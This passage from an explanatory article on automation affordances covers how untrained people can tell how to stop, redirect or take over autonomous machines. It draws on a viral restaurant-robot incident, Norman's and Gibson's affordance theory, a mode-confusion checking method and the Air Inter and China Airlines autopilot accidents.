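# Automation affordances: how untrained people can tell what to do with an autonomous machine

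## What an untrained person needs to know to intervene

An automation affordance is an action that an automated machine makes possible for a person, such as stopping it, redirecting it, freeing it when it is stuck or taking over its task. The study of these affordances takes its central idea from the psychology of perception and many of its methods from human factors engineering, the discipline that fits machines to the people who operate them. For much of its history, that discipline dealt with pilots, plant operators and factory workers, whose employers could train them. But untrained people also encounter restaurant robots, driverless taxis, cars that steer themselves and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's computer or accounts). Sometimes an untrained person is the only one in a position to prevent harm, and whether they can tell what to do and do it in time depends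 partly on design.

### The robot in Cupertino

In March 2026 a video spread online of a humanoid robot dancing at a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California. The robot came too close to a table and slapped it, scattering chopsticks and spilling a few sauces, which was the only damage. According to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026), an employee said that someone had started a more vigorous dance by accident. One worker grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app, two more joined in, and all three had to duck its arms. In *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (SFist, 2026), three workers hold the robot while one repeatedly tries to shut it off by app, but in *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* (The Daily Beast, 2026), they fumble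 with a remote control.

Haidilao denied that anything had malfunctioned. In a statement that The American Bazaar quotes, the company said the movements were preprogrammed and the robot was closer to a dining table than usual because a guest had requested it. The employee's account is compatible with the company's, because a robot can perform a dance exactly as programmed even when it is the wrong dance and the robot is too close to a table.

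Neither account establishes whether the staff had an emergency stop they could use. The robot looked like an X2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, and The American Bazaar suggests that it may have had a kill switch the staff did not know how to work. The columnist Marie Boran argues in *The robot didn't go rogue* that, whether or not the staff had a usable stop, switching such a machine off has to be "obvious, immediate, and practiced".

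If it was an X2, it did have a stop function, but a stranger would have been unlikely to find it. AgiBot's 2025 manual describes two ways to use it. On the handheld controller, a video-game gamepad, the user presses the left shoulder, right shoulder and Create buttons together. In the phone app, the user taps a button in the upper left corner and then confirms the choice, as the app also requires before a performance. On the gamepad, pressing the triangle instead of the right shoulder button tells the robot to wave its left arm. Strictly, an emergency stop is a control whose only purpose is to halt a machine's hazardous motion at once, but all three gamepad buttons have other uses.

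Both routes cut the force in all the joints, so the robot, which is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, collapses. AgiBot tells users to avoid the function except in an emergency. It also forbids them to intervene by hand while the robot is moving, which is what the three workers did. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that the robot froze mid-move when the staff deactivated it. That doesn't fit well with a collapse, so the workers probably ended the dance with some other command.

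### Affordances and signifiers

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, the psychologist James J. Gibson used the word "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on the animal's body and abilities. Steps a metre high, for example, afford climbing to a fit adult but not to a crawling infant. An affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it, and it does not change with a person's needs, so a chair still affords sitting to someone who would rather stand.

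Because affordances in Gibson's sense are relative to the actor, a stop command in an app affords stopping only to someone holding a phone with the app open and connected. Without such a phone, even a diner in the restaurant who had memorized the manual could not have used the command.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word into design in 1988 with *The Design of Everyday Things* and narrowed it to the actions that a person readily perceives. In a room with an armchair and a softball, Gibson's definition covers throwing the chair and sitting on the ball, while Norman's covers only what a visitor would think of doing, which depends on past experience as well as on shape and weight. Designers found the narrower sense useful but stretched it, saying they had put an affordance on a screen when they had drawn a button. Norman (1999) objected to this usage in *Affordance, Conventions,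 and Design*, and in the 2013 edition of the book he offered the word "signifier" instead.

A signifier is a perceivable cue, such as a label, shape, light or sound, that tells a person which action is possible and where. A touchscreen affords touching anywhere on its surface, and a button drawn on it is a signifier that shows where a touch will have an effect. Usage of the terms is still inconsistent, and Koutamanis (2026), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, finds "a disparate body of knowledge and opinion" in design studies. For questions of safety, it is useful to distinguish the two because a machine can lack either the possible action (the affordance) or the cue (the signifier), and the remedies differ. A sticker may be all that a robot with an unmarked stop needs, but it won't help if the robot has no stop.

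William Gaver, in *Technology Affordances*, had drawn a similar line in 1991, between an affordance and the information that reveals it. Doors give a simple example of each combination:

- A flat metal plate suggests pushing, and pushing opens the door. The affordance is perceptible, and a person can act on it without stopping to think.
- A cupboard with a spring latch and no handle also opens to a push, but a guest may stand there hunting for a grip. The affordance is hidden.
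- A pull handle on a door that opens only by pushing is a false affordance. People tug at it.

When an action is impossible and nothing suggests it, as with a blank wall, people do not try it. Gaver calls this correct rejection.

Again assuming the robot was an X2, it had a counterpart to each of the three doors. The servers held it by a strap at its neck, which anyone can see is something to grab. The three-button stop was hidden. A diner who shouted "stop" would have been acting on a false affordance. The robot has a face and can hold a conversation, but in the software version covered by the manual, it accepts speech only through a separate microphone. AgiBot's listed voice commands cover songs, poems, gestures, facial expressions and a few steps in each direction, but not stopping.

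### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Norman also described two gaps people face when using a device. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the action that would achieve it, as when someone in an unfamiliar shower wants warmer water but cannot see which way to turn the tap. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between the system's state and what the person can tell about it. If the water stays cold after they turn the tap, they cannot tell whether the hot water is still on its way or they turned the tap the wrong way.

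Norman divided the crossing of these gulfs into stages. A person starts with a goal, forms an intention, works out a specific action and performs it, then perceives what has happened, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Signifiers help with the stages up to and including the action, and feedback helps with the stages after it. Feedback is what a system shows a person about its state and the effect of their last action.

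The gulf of execution is easy to see in the Cupertino video, where one worker searches for a command while others hold on to the robot. The gulf of evaluation is less obvious but may have mattered as much. KTVU describes customers laughing and filming before the robot reached the table. The robot wore a bib with the words "I'm good", and in Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* it keeps a cheerful expression while it flails with a sauce-stained hand. Its face gave no indication of what its arms would do next. None of the reports mentions anything on the robot's body that showed which dance it was performing or how much of the dance was left.

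A state like this, which determines what a given input will do, is called a mode. The X2 has several modes, and it accepts commands for arm gestures in a standing mode but not in a walking mode. A person who is wrong about which mode a machine is in, or about what that mode does, has mode confusion, which is a common source of trouble with automation.

Onlookers may not know whether a machine is acting on its own. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) describes a video in which a shop robot appears to kick a man who had pushed it. Some viewers took this for self-defence, while others wondered whether somebody was controlling the robot remotely. Shouting to whoever holds the controller may well stop a remote-controlled robot, but it wastes critical seconds if the robot is autonomous.

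### Six steps to a successful intervention

Norman's cycle begins with a person who already has a goal and is free to try things out. Someone who has to intervene may not yet know there is a problem, may have no right to touch the machine, and has little time. Adding these difficulties to Norman's two gulfs gives six steps.

1. Notice the problem. A wild dance looks like entertainment until it hits a table, and a car drifting slowly out of its lane looks for a while like a car in its lane.
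2. Grasp the machine's state, at least roughly: what it is doing, whether it will carry on, and who or what is controlling it.
3. Find an action that is available to this person, from this spot, with what is in reach.
4. Dare to take it. A server may fear a blow from the arms, the price of a broken robot or the manager's anger. AgiBot's own warnings that an emergency stop can damage the machine will not embolden anyone who has read them.
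5. Do it in time.
6. See that it worked, and try something else if it did not.

A person can fail at any of the six steps. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of the people who reach each step get through it. Then about 53 in a hundred (0.9 to the sixth power) complete all six. Making the third step perfect, say with a large red button, raises the total only to 59. Real people do not move through the steps so neatly. They grab the machine first and work out its state later, or they try the app, fail and go back to holding on. Even so, a good button may do little for a bystander who thinks the trouble is part of the show.

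Time is different because the first five steps share it. Noticing, understanding, searching, hesitating and acting must together take less time than remains before the harm. At the restaurant, nobody had time to prevent the first slap on the table, and the staff could only hope to prevent the next one. They had about a minute to work out how to stop the robot while it kept dancing. If a pan of boiling broth had been next to it, they might have had only a second or two.

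### Kinds of person and kinds of intervention

AgiBot wrote its manual for operators. An operator is responsible for running or supervising an automated system and usually has training for it. AgiBot asks all operators to learn the emergency response, but no report establishes whether anyone at the restaurant had learned it. A server who had only tapped the command for a greeting would count as a lay user, someone who uses or meets an automated system without training on it. The diners were bystanders, lay people who are near such a system but haven't chosen to use it, except possibly the guest who asked for the robot to come closer.

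The operator has the controller and the authority to use it. A lay user may have the controller but not know which buttons matter. A bystander usually has neither the controller nor that knowledge, but may be the nearest person and the first to see what is happening. Training can make up for a hidden affordance for an operator, but nobody can count on a bystander being trained. The bystander has only the signifiers on the machine and habits from other machines, such as expecting a big red button to mean stop.

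A person can stop a machine, redirect it by giving it a different goal or path and letting it carry on, or help it by supplying something it lacks. For example, an X2 that has fallen over can get up by itself only after a person has checked that its limbs are not crossed, confirmed this in the app and swiped the screen. An override is a human action that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing, as when a driver brakes against the cruise control. Stopping the machine is the crudest override. Other overrides leave the person in charge of the task, so the person needs the skill to perform it.

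Stopping a machine is not always the best choice, even though it is the obvious one. A 35-kilogram robot that goes limp and falls among hot pots could do more harm than one that keeps dancing, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. In Cupertino, the easiest remedy was probably to move the robot into open space, where its arms did no damage. The workers tried to do this by pulling it away from the tables, which AgiBot prohibits but which was the only action that required no app, gamepad or manual.

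Evidence on how people manage these steps comes from very different sources. Accident investigators reconstruct failures in aircraft and cars, while surveys and simulator studies include pilots and drivers who have never crashed. Experimenters have tested whether bystanders understand a machine's signals and whether they step in. In trials of automated defibrillators, untrained people have used an emergency machine. Observers have watched robots and driverless taxis in public, and software companies have records of how people approve their agents' actions and interrupt them. Safety standards and laws show what makers must provide, but not whether people can use it.

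## Theory: how controls mislead people and how designers can check them

Most theory about failed interventions is based on people whose job was to intervene, such as plant operators and pilots. Much of it applies more strongly to lay users, because the usual remedy is training, which they don't have.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Automation makes people worse at the two kinds of task that usually remain, which are watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

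Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. After months of only watching, the same operator may swing above and below the target as a beginner does, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or a clumsy correction. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this knowledge when something is probably wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

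Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they are made.

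Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in training. Nobody makes that investment for lay users. In *History and future of human-automation interaction* (2019), Janssen, Donker and colleagues reviewed fifty years of articles in one journal and found a shift towards automation for non-professional users, who have often had no training and do not know the system's limits. They cite the automated car as a case where such users also face urgent, dangerous situations. Lay users therefore start out roughly as unprepared as Bainbridge feared operators would become. Bystanders who have just met a robot do have one advantage, because they have not yet learned to ignore it.

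Bainbridge also proposed rules for whether a person or the system should respond to a failure. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process has to be stabilized instead, as with an aircraft in flight, a person can handle it only when the process can run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

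By this rule, designers should not have relied on the diners in Cupertino to prevent the robot's first slap on the table. But the rule doesn't justify denying diners a way to stop the robot, because a stop control may prevent some harm even if the safety case does not depend on it.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Hidden compensation is also central to Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), published by the Royal Society in 1990. Norman attributed the trouble to poor feedback rather than too much automation.

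In one of Norman's two autopilot cases, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

The other case ended better. In a 1987 report, a captain said the flight engineer was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank but noticed that the level in the number 3 tank was dropping. The captain sent the engineer to look out of a cabin window, and meanwhile saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. It was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds without alerting the crew.

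In both cases the autopilot physically moved the pilots' control wheel, so the crew could in principle have seen the problem early. Norman compares this with the captain handing the aircraft to the first officer. Flying would be just as automatic from the captain's point of view, but the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". On this argument, the problem was that the autopilot kept making corrections without alerting the crew.

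Norman's third case involves human pilots rather than automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The captain died, possibly of a heart attack before the crash. The first officer had made nearly all the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered and often flew low. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. In earlier simulator trials at United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem, and was often reluctant to take control. Even trained people can be misled by another person's silence, and they can hesitate to take control when they have every right to.

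The Cape Cod crash also weakens the thought experiment, because it shows that a human colleague does not always speak up. Three chosen cases cannot show how often better feedback would have prevented an accident. Norman's explanation also shifted. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman recalled arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. Better feedback may not help a supervisor who has stopped watching the machine.

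Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to present feedback well. Adding alarms was a poor solution because each instrument sounded its own buzzer at its own threshold, which led to more and more buzzers. Norman wanted continual, natural feedback, like the chatter of a good crew. That suits a captain on a long flight better than a passer-by, who hasn't seen how much a robot usually corrects its course and so can't tell when it is correcting more than usual. A passer-by needs to be able to read the machine's state at a glance.

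### Modes and mode confusion

Feedback about state matters most when the same action has different effects at different times. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early word processors at Xerox, defined a mode as a state of the user interface that lasts for some time, belongs to no particular object and does nothing except determine how the system interprets input. Caps Lock is an example.

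Jef Raskin, an interface designer, brought the user into the definition. In *The Humane Interface*, Raskin called an interface modal with respect to a gesture when two conditions hold:

- the interface will respond to the gesture in one of several ways, depending on its current state
- that state is not the user's locus of attention, meaning what the user is attending to at the time.

In Raskin's sense, Caps Lock is not a mode for someone who has just pressed it on purpose and is thinking about it, but it may become one ten minutes later if they have stopped thinking about it.

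Tesler's definition is too narrow for a robot, whose state also determines what it does when nobody touches it. Janssen and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a mode determines how the machine responds to both user input and changes in its surroundings. Ordinary and adaptive cruise control, for example, are different modes because only the adaptive one slows down for a slower car ahead. Raskin's focus on attention is still useful for bystanders, who rarely attend to the internal state of an unfamiliar machine, so almost any button with more than one effect is modal for them.

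Mode confusion is a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in, or about what some input or event will do in that mode. For example, a person may think a paused robot is still running, or may know that it is paused but not realize that it will restart by itself.

Confusion of either kind can turn a sensible action into a harmful one. In January 2015, the crew of the *Red7 Alliance*, a supply vessel in the Kiel Canal, used the thruster levers in a way that did not suit the levers' current mode. The ship accelerated instead of stopping, and hit a lock gate. Confusion can also cause harm when nobody touches a control, such as when someone reaches under a robot they wrongly believe is off.

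*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show the current mode, how the system works in it, what it aims to do, and what would make it switch modes. The last item is important because automation can change modes without a human command, and Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that such changes can surprise airline pilots. A cockpit has room for all this information, but the designer of a pavement robot has to choose the one or two facts that a stranger needs.

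### Checking a design with two models

Designers can look for mode confusion before they build anything. In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a method that compares how a machine behaves with how its user believes it behaves. It is a type of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system does or does not have a desirable property (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*). In outline, the method has five steps.

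1. Model the machine as a set of states and transitions. A transition is a rule such as "in the driving state, a press of the button leads to the paused state". Some transitions follow a person's action, and others happen automatically.
2. Decide which differences between states matter for the person's task, and group the states accordingly. A passer-by does not need to know which street a robot is heading for, but may need to know whether it will stay where it is.
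3. Model the user's beliefs in the same form: the conditions the person thinks the machine can be in, and what the person thinks each action or event does.
4. Run both models together. Start from a pair in which the belief is correct, apply every possible event to both models, and write down each new pair of machine state and belief. Repeat until no new pairs appear.
5. Search the list of pairs for disagreements.

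Degani and Heymann distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- In an **error state**, the person believes the machine is in one group of states when it is in another.
- In a **blocking state**, the machine can make a transition that is missing from the person's model. The person does not know that an action is available, or that it has that effect.
- In an **augmenting state**, the person's model contains a transition that the machine cannot make. The person expects an action to work, and it does not.

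Blocking and augmenting states resemble Gaver's hidden and false affordances, but a designer can find these states systematically, including those that appear only after an unusual sequence of events.

The search always ends, because a machine with *n* states and a user with *k* possible beliefs can form at most *n* × *k* pairs. But *n* grows quickly (ten components with two positions each have 1,024 combinations), so engineers use model-checking software to search every reachable combination. When the software finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

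### A delivery robot with one button

A hypothetical delivery robot has a single button marked "STOP". Pressing the button pauses the robot if it is moving and makes it move again if it is paused. The robot also halts by itself when something blocks its path and drives on when the path is clear. The designer forgot to make the button do anything during such a halt.

The robot therefore has three states: driving, waiting and paused. A person about to reach under it needs to know whether it will stay still until somebody deliberately restarts it. A paused robot will, but a driving or waiting one may move at any time.

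Suppose a bystander takes the label literally. In their model, one press makes a robot that may move stay put, and further presses do nothing. We also assume, generously, that they know a robot that stopped by itself may start moving again. Running the two models together gives these results, where both branches start from the same point.

| Event | Robot | Bystander's belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
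| Start | Driving | May move | Agreement |
| Branch 1: bystander presses | Paused | Stays put | Blocking state: another press would restart the robot, but the bystander thinks it would do nothing |
| Someone presses again | Driving | Stays put | Error state |
| Branch 2: something blocks the path | Waiting | May move | Augmenting state: the bystander thinks a press would hold the robot, but it would do nothing |
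| Bystander presses | Waiting | Stays put | Error state |
| The path clears | Driving | Stays put | Error state |

A double press could happen if the robot takes a second to brake and an anxious person presses again, or if two people run up and each press once. The bystander will notice the mistake when the robot moves, but by then a hand may be under a wheel. Branch 2 is harder to notice because a waiting robot and a paused robot look the same. The bystander presses "STOP", the robot stands still, and the press seems to have worked.

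An obvious fix is to make the button do only what its label describes. In the second design, a press pauses the robot from any state, and another press changes nothing. Only remote assistance, meaning staff at a distance who advise or direct the robot, can restart it. When the designer repeats the check, a press leads from driving or waiting to paused, the bystander correctly believes that the robot will stay put, and both branches in the table are safe.

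But the new design adds a new transition that leads to the same error state. When remote staff restart the robot, it goes from paused to driving while the bystander still believes that it will stay put. The bystander may be kneeling beside the robot at that moment, for example to free a dog's lead from its axle.

A third design adds a warning state. Before any restart, the robot beeps and flashes "MOVING OFF" for five seconds, and a press during that time pauses it again. If the bystander understands the warning, their belief changes from "stays put" to "may move" before the robot moves. The check now produces four pairs, in which the driving, waiting and warning states go with "may move" and the paused state goes with "stays put". This bystander no longer faces any error, blocking or augmenting states.

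### What the check assumes about people

The result holds only for people who share the modelled beliefs. Someone used to the play and pause button on a phone expects a second press to restart the robot. The double press in the original design does not surprise them, but the useless press during a halt still does. In the third design, this person may press the button on a paused robot and wrongly think it is about to leave. That is also an error state, but a fairly safe one, since it makes the person step back.

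A more worrying bystander assumes that any robot standing still is switched off. Even the third design has an error state for this person, and it can occur without anyone pressing anything. The robot stops for an obstacle, and the bystander reaches under it. A light showing that the robot is ready to move might help if people understand it. A designer can run the check for several kinds of user, but has to observe people to learn which kinds exist and how common they are.

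The method also assumes that the user perceives each event in the model, updates their belief correctly and does not forget. According to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), formal methods for human-automation interaction mostly rely on static models of people, or on models of how people ought to behave. The paper's alternative is to run ACT-R, a computer simulation of human cognition, and automatically learn a model with a limited number of states from the simulated behaviour. Software then searches for a strategy that lets the automation cope with that behaviour, and tests the strategy in simulation against the full cognitive model. This approach relies on a psychological theory instead of the designer's guess about the user, but it still does not test the design with untrained people.

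The check mainly covers three of the six steps to a successful intervention: understanding the machine's state, choosing an action and seeing whether it worked. It does not measure whether a person notices the problem, dares to touch the robot or acts quickly enough. For example, a stop button can pass the check even if it is on the side of the robot that faces the wall.

### Help that the machine did not ask for

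The delivery robot's button is useful only if strangers should be able to stop the robot. A designer could instead have the robot call for help whenever it is in trouble, but the robot would first have to detect the trouble, often with the same sensors and software that failed to prevent it.

*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives the example of a factory worker who drops a contact lens in front of a delivery vehicle. The vehicle cannot see the lens, so it has no reason to stop or ask anything. The worker knows what is wrong and needs a way to stop the vehicle immediately. Harel and colleagues also ask how workers could call the vehicle back after giving it the wrong package, or tell it to use a particular ramp when emergency work blocks its route. A stop button alone would not be enough in those cases, because people would need to redirect the vehicle.

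Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, turn this into a design principle called passive acceptance of help. An autonomous system should let people help it even when it has not detected that it needs help. A passer-by should be able to tell a driverless vehicle about danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to override the vehicle's decisions or stop it. If the machine is stuck without a connection, a screen or even a printed sticker should identify it, so that people nearby can act themselves or contact its owner. They base the principle on the claim that designers can never foresee every situation. New objects appear after a system is built, machines end up in places their developers never considered, and events that nobody planned for can happen together.

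When a machine offers no official way to intervene, people may do so through its sensors. In an example from *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), the user of a self-parking car could stop it and let it resume, or stand between the car and a tree so that it changes direction sooner. The paper calls this brave and says it would be better if the car recognized the obstacle as a human intervention and remembered it, so that the person did not have to keep standing there. A proper intervention interface would also let people revise unwanted effects and end the intervention.

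The first argument against letting anyone stop an autonomous machine is that pranksters, thieves and people with a grudge could stop it too. Harel and colleagues themselves expect autonomous systems to face more hostile human actions, including systematic searches for weaknesses, and a public stop button is an obvious weakness. People have already misused the ways of stopping driverless vehicles in public. A thief could use the button to hold a delivery robot in a quiet street, and a harasser could use it to trap a passenger in a taxi.

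Well-meaning bystanders also make mistakes. They may mistake a robot's normal pause at a kerb for a fault, or stop a car that was about to clear a junction. If the machine is right much more often than the public, most public interventions will be unnecessary. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) presents a ten-level scale of automation. At the top level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. For a bystander, a machine without public controls is close to that level, even if a remote operator can still command it.

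Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine can be highly automated and still give people a high level of control. Lifts coordinate themselves automatically while passengers choose their floors and follow the lift's progress on a display, and people can stop an automatic dishwasher to add a plate. However, interrupting these machines does little harm. Stopping a dishwasher needlessly wastes a few seconds, while stopping a car on a motorway could be dangerous.

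### What a public stop is worth

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. The harm that a public stop avoids is the chance that the machine misses a hazard, times the chance that a person notices the hazard, finds the control and acts in time, times the harm the hazard would cause. Subtracting the cost of needless stops gives the value of the control:

value = (*m* × *n* × *f* × *t* × *H*) − (*s* × *c*)

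Here *m* is the chance per trip that the machine misses a hazard, and *n* is the chance that a person notices it. *f* is the chance that someone who has noticed finds the control, and *t* is the chance that someone who has found it dares to use it and does so in time. *H* is the harm in money, *s* is the number of needless stops per trip, and *c* is the average cost of each stop, including any danger it creates.

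The hypothetical figures below compare an unmarked stop button with a clearly marked one over 100,000 robot trips.

| | Unmarked button | Marked button |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the robot misses | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a person notices | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finding the control | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of acting in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm per hazard | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm avoided | $25,000 | $100,000 |
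| Needless stops | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cost of needless stops at $20 each | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Net value | $21,000 | $60,000 |

The signifier raises *f*, the chance of finding the control, from 0.2 to 0.8, which quadruples the harm avoided. A clear signifier might also save a second or two of searching and so raise *t*, an effect the table leaves out. But it also makes the button more visible to people who should not press it, so the marked button has ten times as many needless stops.

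At $20 per needless stop, the marked button is clearly better. If each needless stop costs $60, perhaps because a worker has to travel to the robot, the marked button loses $20,000 over the 100,000 trips, while the unmarked one still gains $13,000. The unmarked button becomes the better choice above about $42 per needless stop. People who disagree about public controls may therefore accept the same argument and differ only about the values of *s* and *c*.

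The value of public control also falls as machines improve. If the robot misses one hazard instead of ten in 100,000 trips, the marked button prevents only $10,000 of harm and still causes $40,000 of needless stops. If each hazard were ten times as harmful, the harm prevented would again exceed the cost of the stops. The argument of Marron and colleagues matters here because *m* includes hazards that no one has thought of, which makes it the hardest number to estimate before a machine has operated in public for years.

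A designer can often do more by making needless stops less disruptive than by hiding the button. Remote staff could look through the robot's cameras and release it within seconds, or the robot could resume automatically after half a minute if nobody pressed again. But an automatic restart would bring back the error state from the second design, in which the robot drives off while the person beside it believes it will stay put. The robot would have to give the same warning before moving, and the bystander would have to understand it.

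## Accident investigations in aircraft and cars

Aircraft and cars have had controls with the same flaw as the hypothetical one-button delivery robot, where an action that works in one mode does something else, or nothing, in another. When such a control may have contributed to a crash, investigators try to establish what the machine was doing, what the person believed, which action would have worked and what the displays showed. They can do this in most detail for airliners, which record both the controls and the voices in the cockpit. Pilots are trained, but in the two best-documented cockpit cases the crews were new to their autopilot or did not fully understand it. Drivers have since had similar trouble in ordinary cars.

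### Air Inter 148: one dial for two kinds of descent

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was descending towards Strasbourg in darkness and cloud, with its autopilot on, when it flew into a mountain. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The fullest account is the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

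The A320's pilots could set the autopilot's descent in two ways. In flight path angle mode they chose the steepness of the path in degrees, and in vertical speed mode they chose how many feet to lose per minute. A button in the middle of the autopilot panel switched between the modes. A single knob further to the right set the value for both, and a single window displayed it. The window left off the last two digits of a vertical speed. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" and a descent of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3".

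The captain had briefed a descent at 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at a steady 3,300 feet per minute. An angle fixes how much height an aircraft loses over a given distance, so the rate of descent depends on its speed over the ground:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet per minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so a descent at that angle loses roughly 820 feet per minute, close to the commission's figure of about 800 for the intended descent.

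| | Angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Descent rate at 140 knots | about 820 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Angle at 140 knots | 3.3 degrees | about 13 degrees |
| Time to lose 2,380 feet | almost 3 minutes | about 43 seconds |

The 2,380 feet in the last row is the aircraft's altitude before the descent minus the height of the crash site. The aircraft was flying faster than 140 knots, so its actual path was closer to 10 degrees, but this did not give the crew any more time.

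The displays contained several clues. Letters in the window indicated the mode, but they were a third the size of the numerals, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. The commission estimated that the vertical speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot, was centred because the autopilot was following its setting exactly. Centred bars normally mean that all is well.

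Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway after a turn that had left them off course. Twenty-eight seconds before the crash, the captain extended the airbrakes, so he had probably seen that the aircraft was going too fast, but he did not look for the cause. The aircraft had no system to warn of approaching ground. Air Inter had decided against fitting one after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms.

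The crew could have switched modes, dialled in a smaller number or pulled the nose up. Seven weeks earlier, when another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet per minute, the captain had overridden the autopilot to flatten the descent. He knew how to intervene near Strasbourg but apparently never noticed that he needed to.

The commission could not establish with certainty why the setting was wrong. It called two explanations "quite probable":

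- The crew believed the autopilot was in angle mode. They had either forgotten to switch modes or pressed an identical button near the knob, which changed the altitude display to metres.
- The captain knew that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode but dialled "33" from memory without thinking about the units.

Only the explanation about the wrong mode is a case of mode confusion. The commission could not rule out a technical fault, though one was "not very probable", and it could not show that the panel's layout had caused the accident. The official finding is therefore weaker support for mode confusion than it might seem from how often the crash is cited as an example.

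The captain had only 162 hours of experience on the A320, and the co-pilot had 61. The commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours to learn the limits of their own knowledge of such an aircraft. By that standard, someone who borrows an unfamiliar car for a day has far too little time to learn what they don't know about it.

Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of a vertical speed, so that the same setting would read "-3300". The extra digits would help a pilot who had forgotten either the mode or the units, so designers did not need to know which explanation was right. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism used the same reasoning at the start of its report to defend recommendations on unproven points, because "doubt must be of ultimate benefit to safety".

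### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand towards Nagoya in Japan. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch on the throttles that starts a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the go-around mode. One of them then switched on the autopilot, possibly to bring the aircraft back to the path. But the go-around mode was still active, so the autopilot commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control column forward to descend.

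In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot, but in go-around mode and the last part of landing mode, no push would, however hard. FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains that the first officer's push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to bring the nose down, and the autopilot compensated by tilting the whole horizontal tailplane the other way. The tailplane has about three times the elevators' area, so it had more effect on the aircraft. The tailplane reached its nose-up limit in about 30 seconds.

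Two other actions that seemed reasonable also failed. The crew tried to change from go-around mode to landing mode, but landing mode was the only mode that could not directly replace go-around mode. The first officer tried the trim switches on the control column, which normally adjust the tailplane but had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. In Degani and Heymann's terms, both situations were augmenting states.

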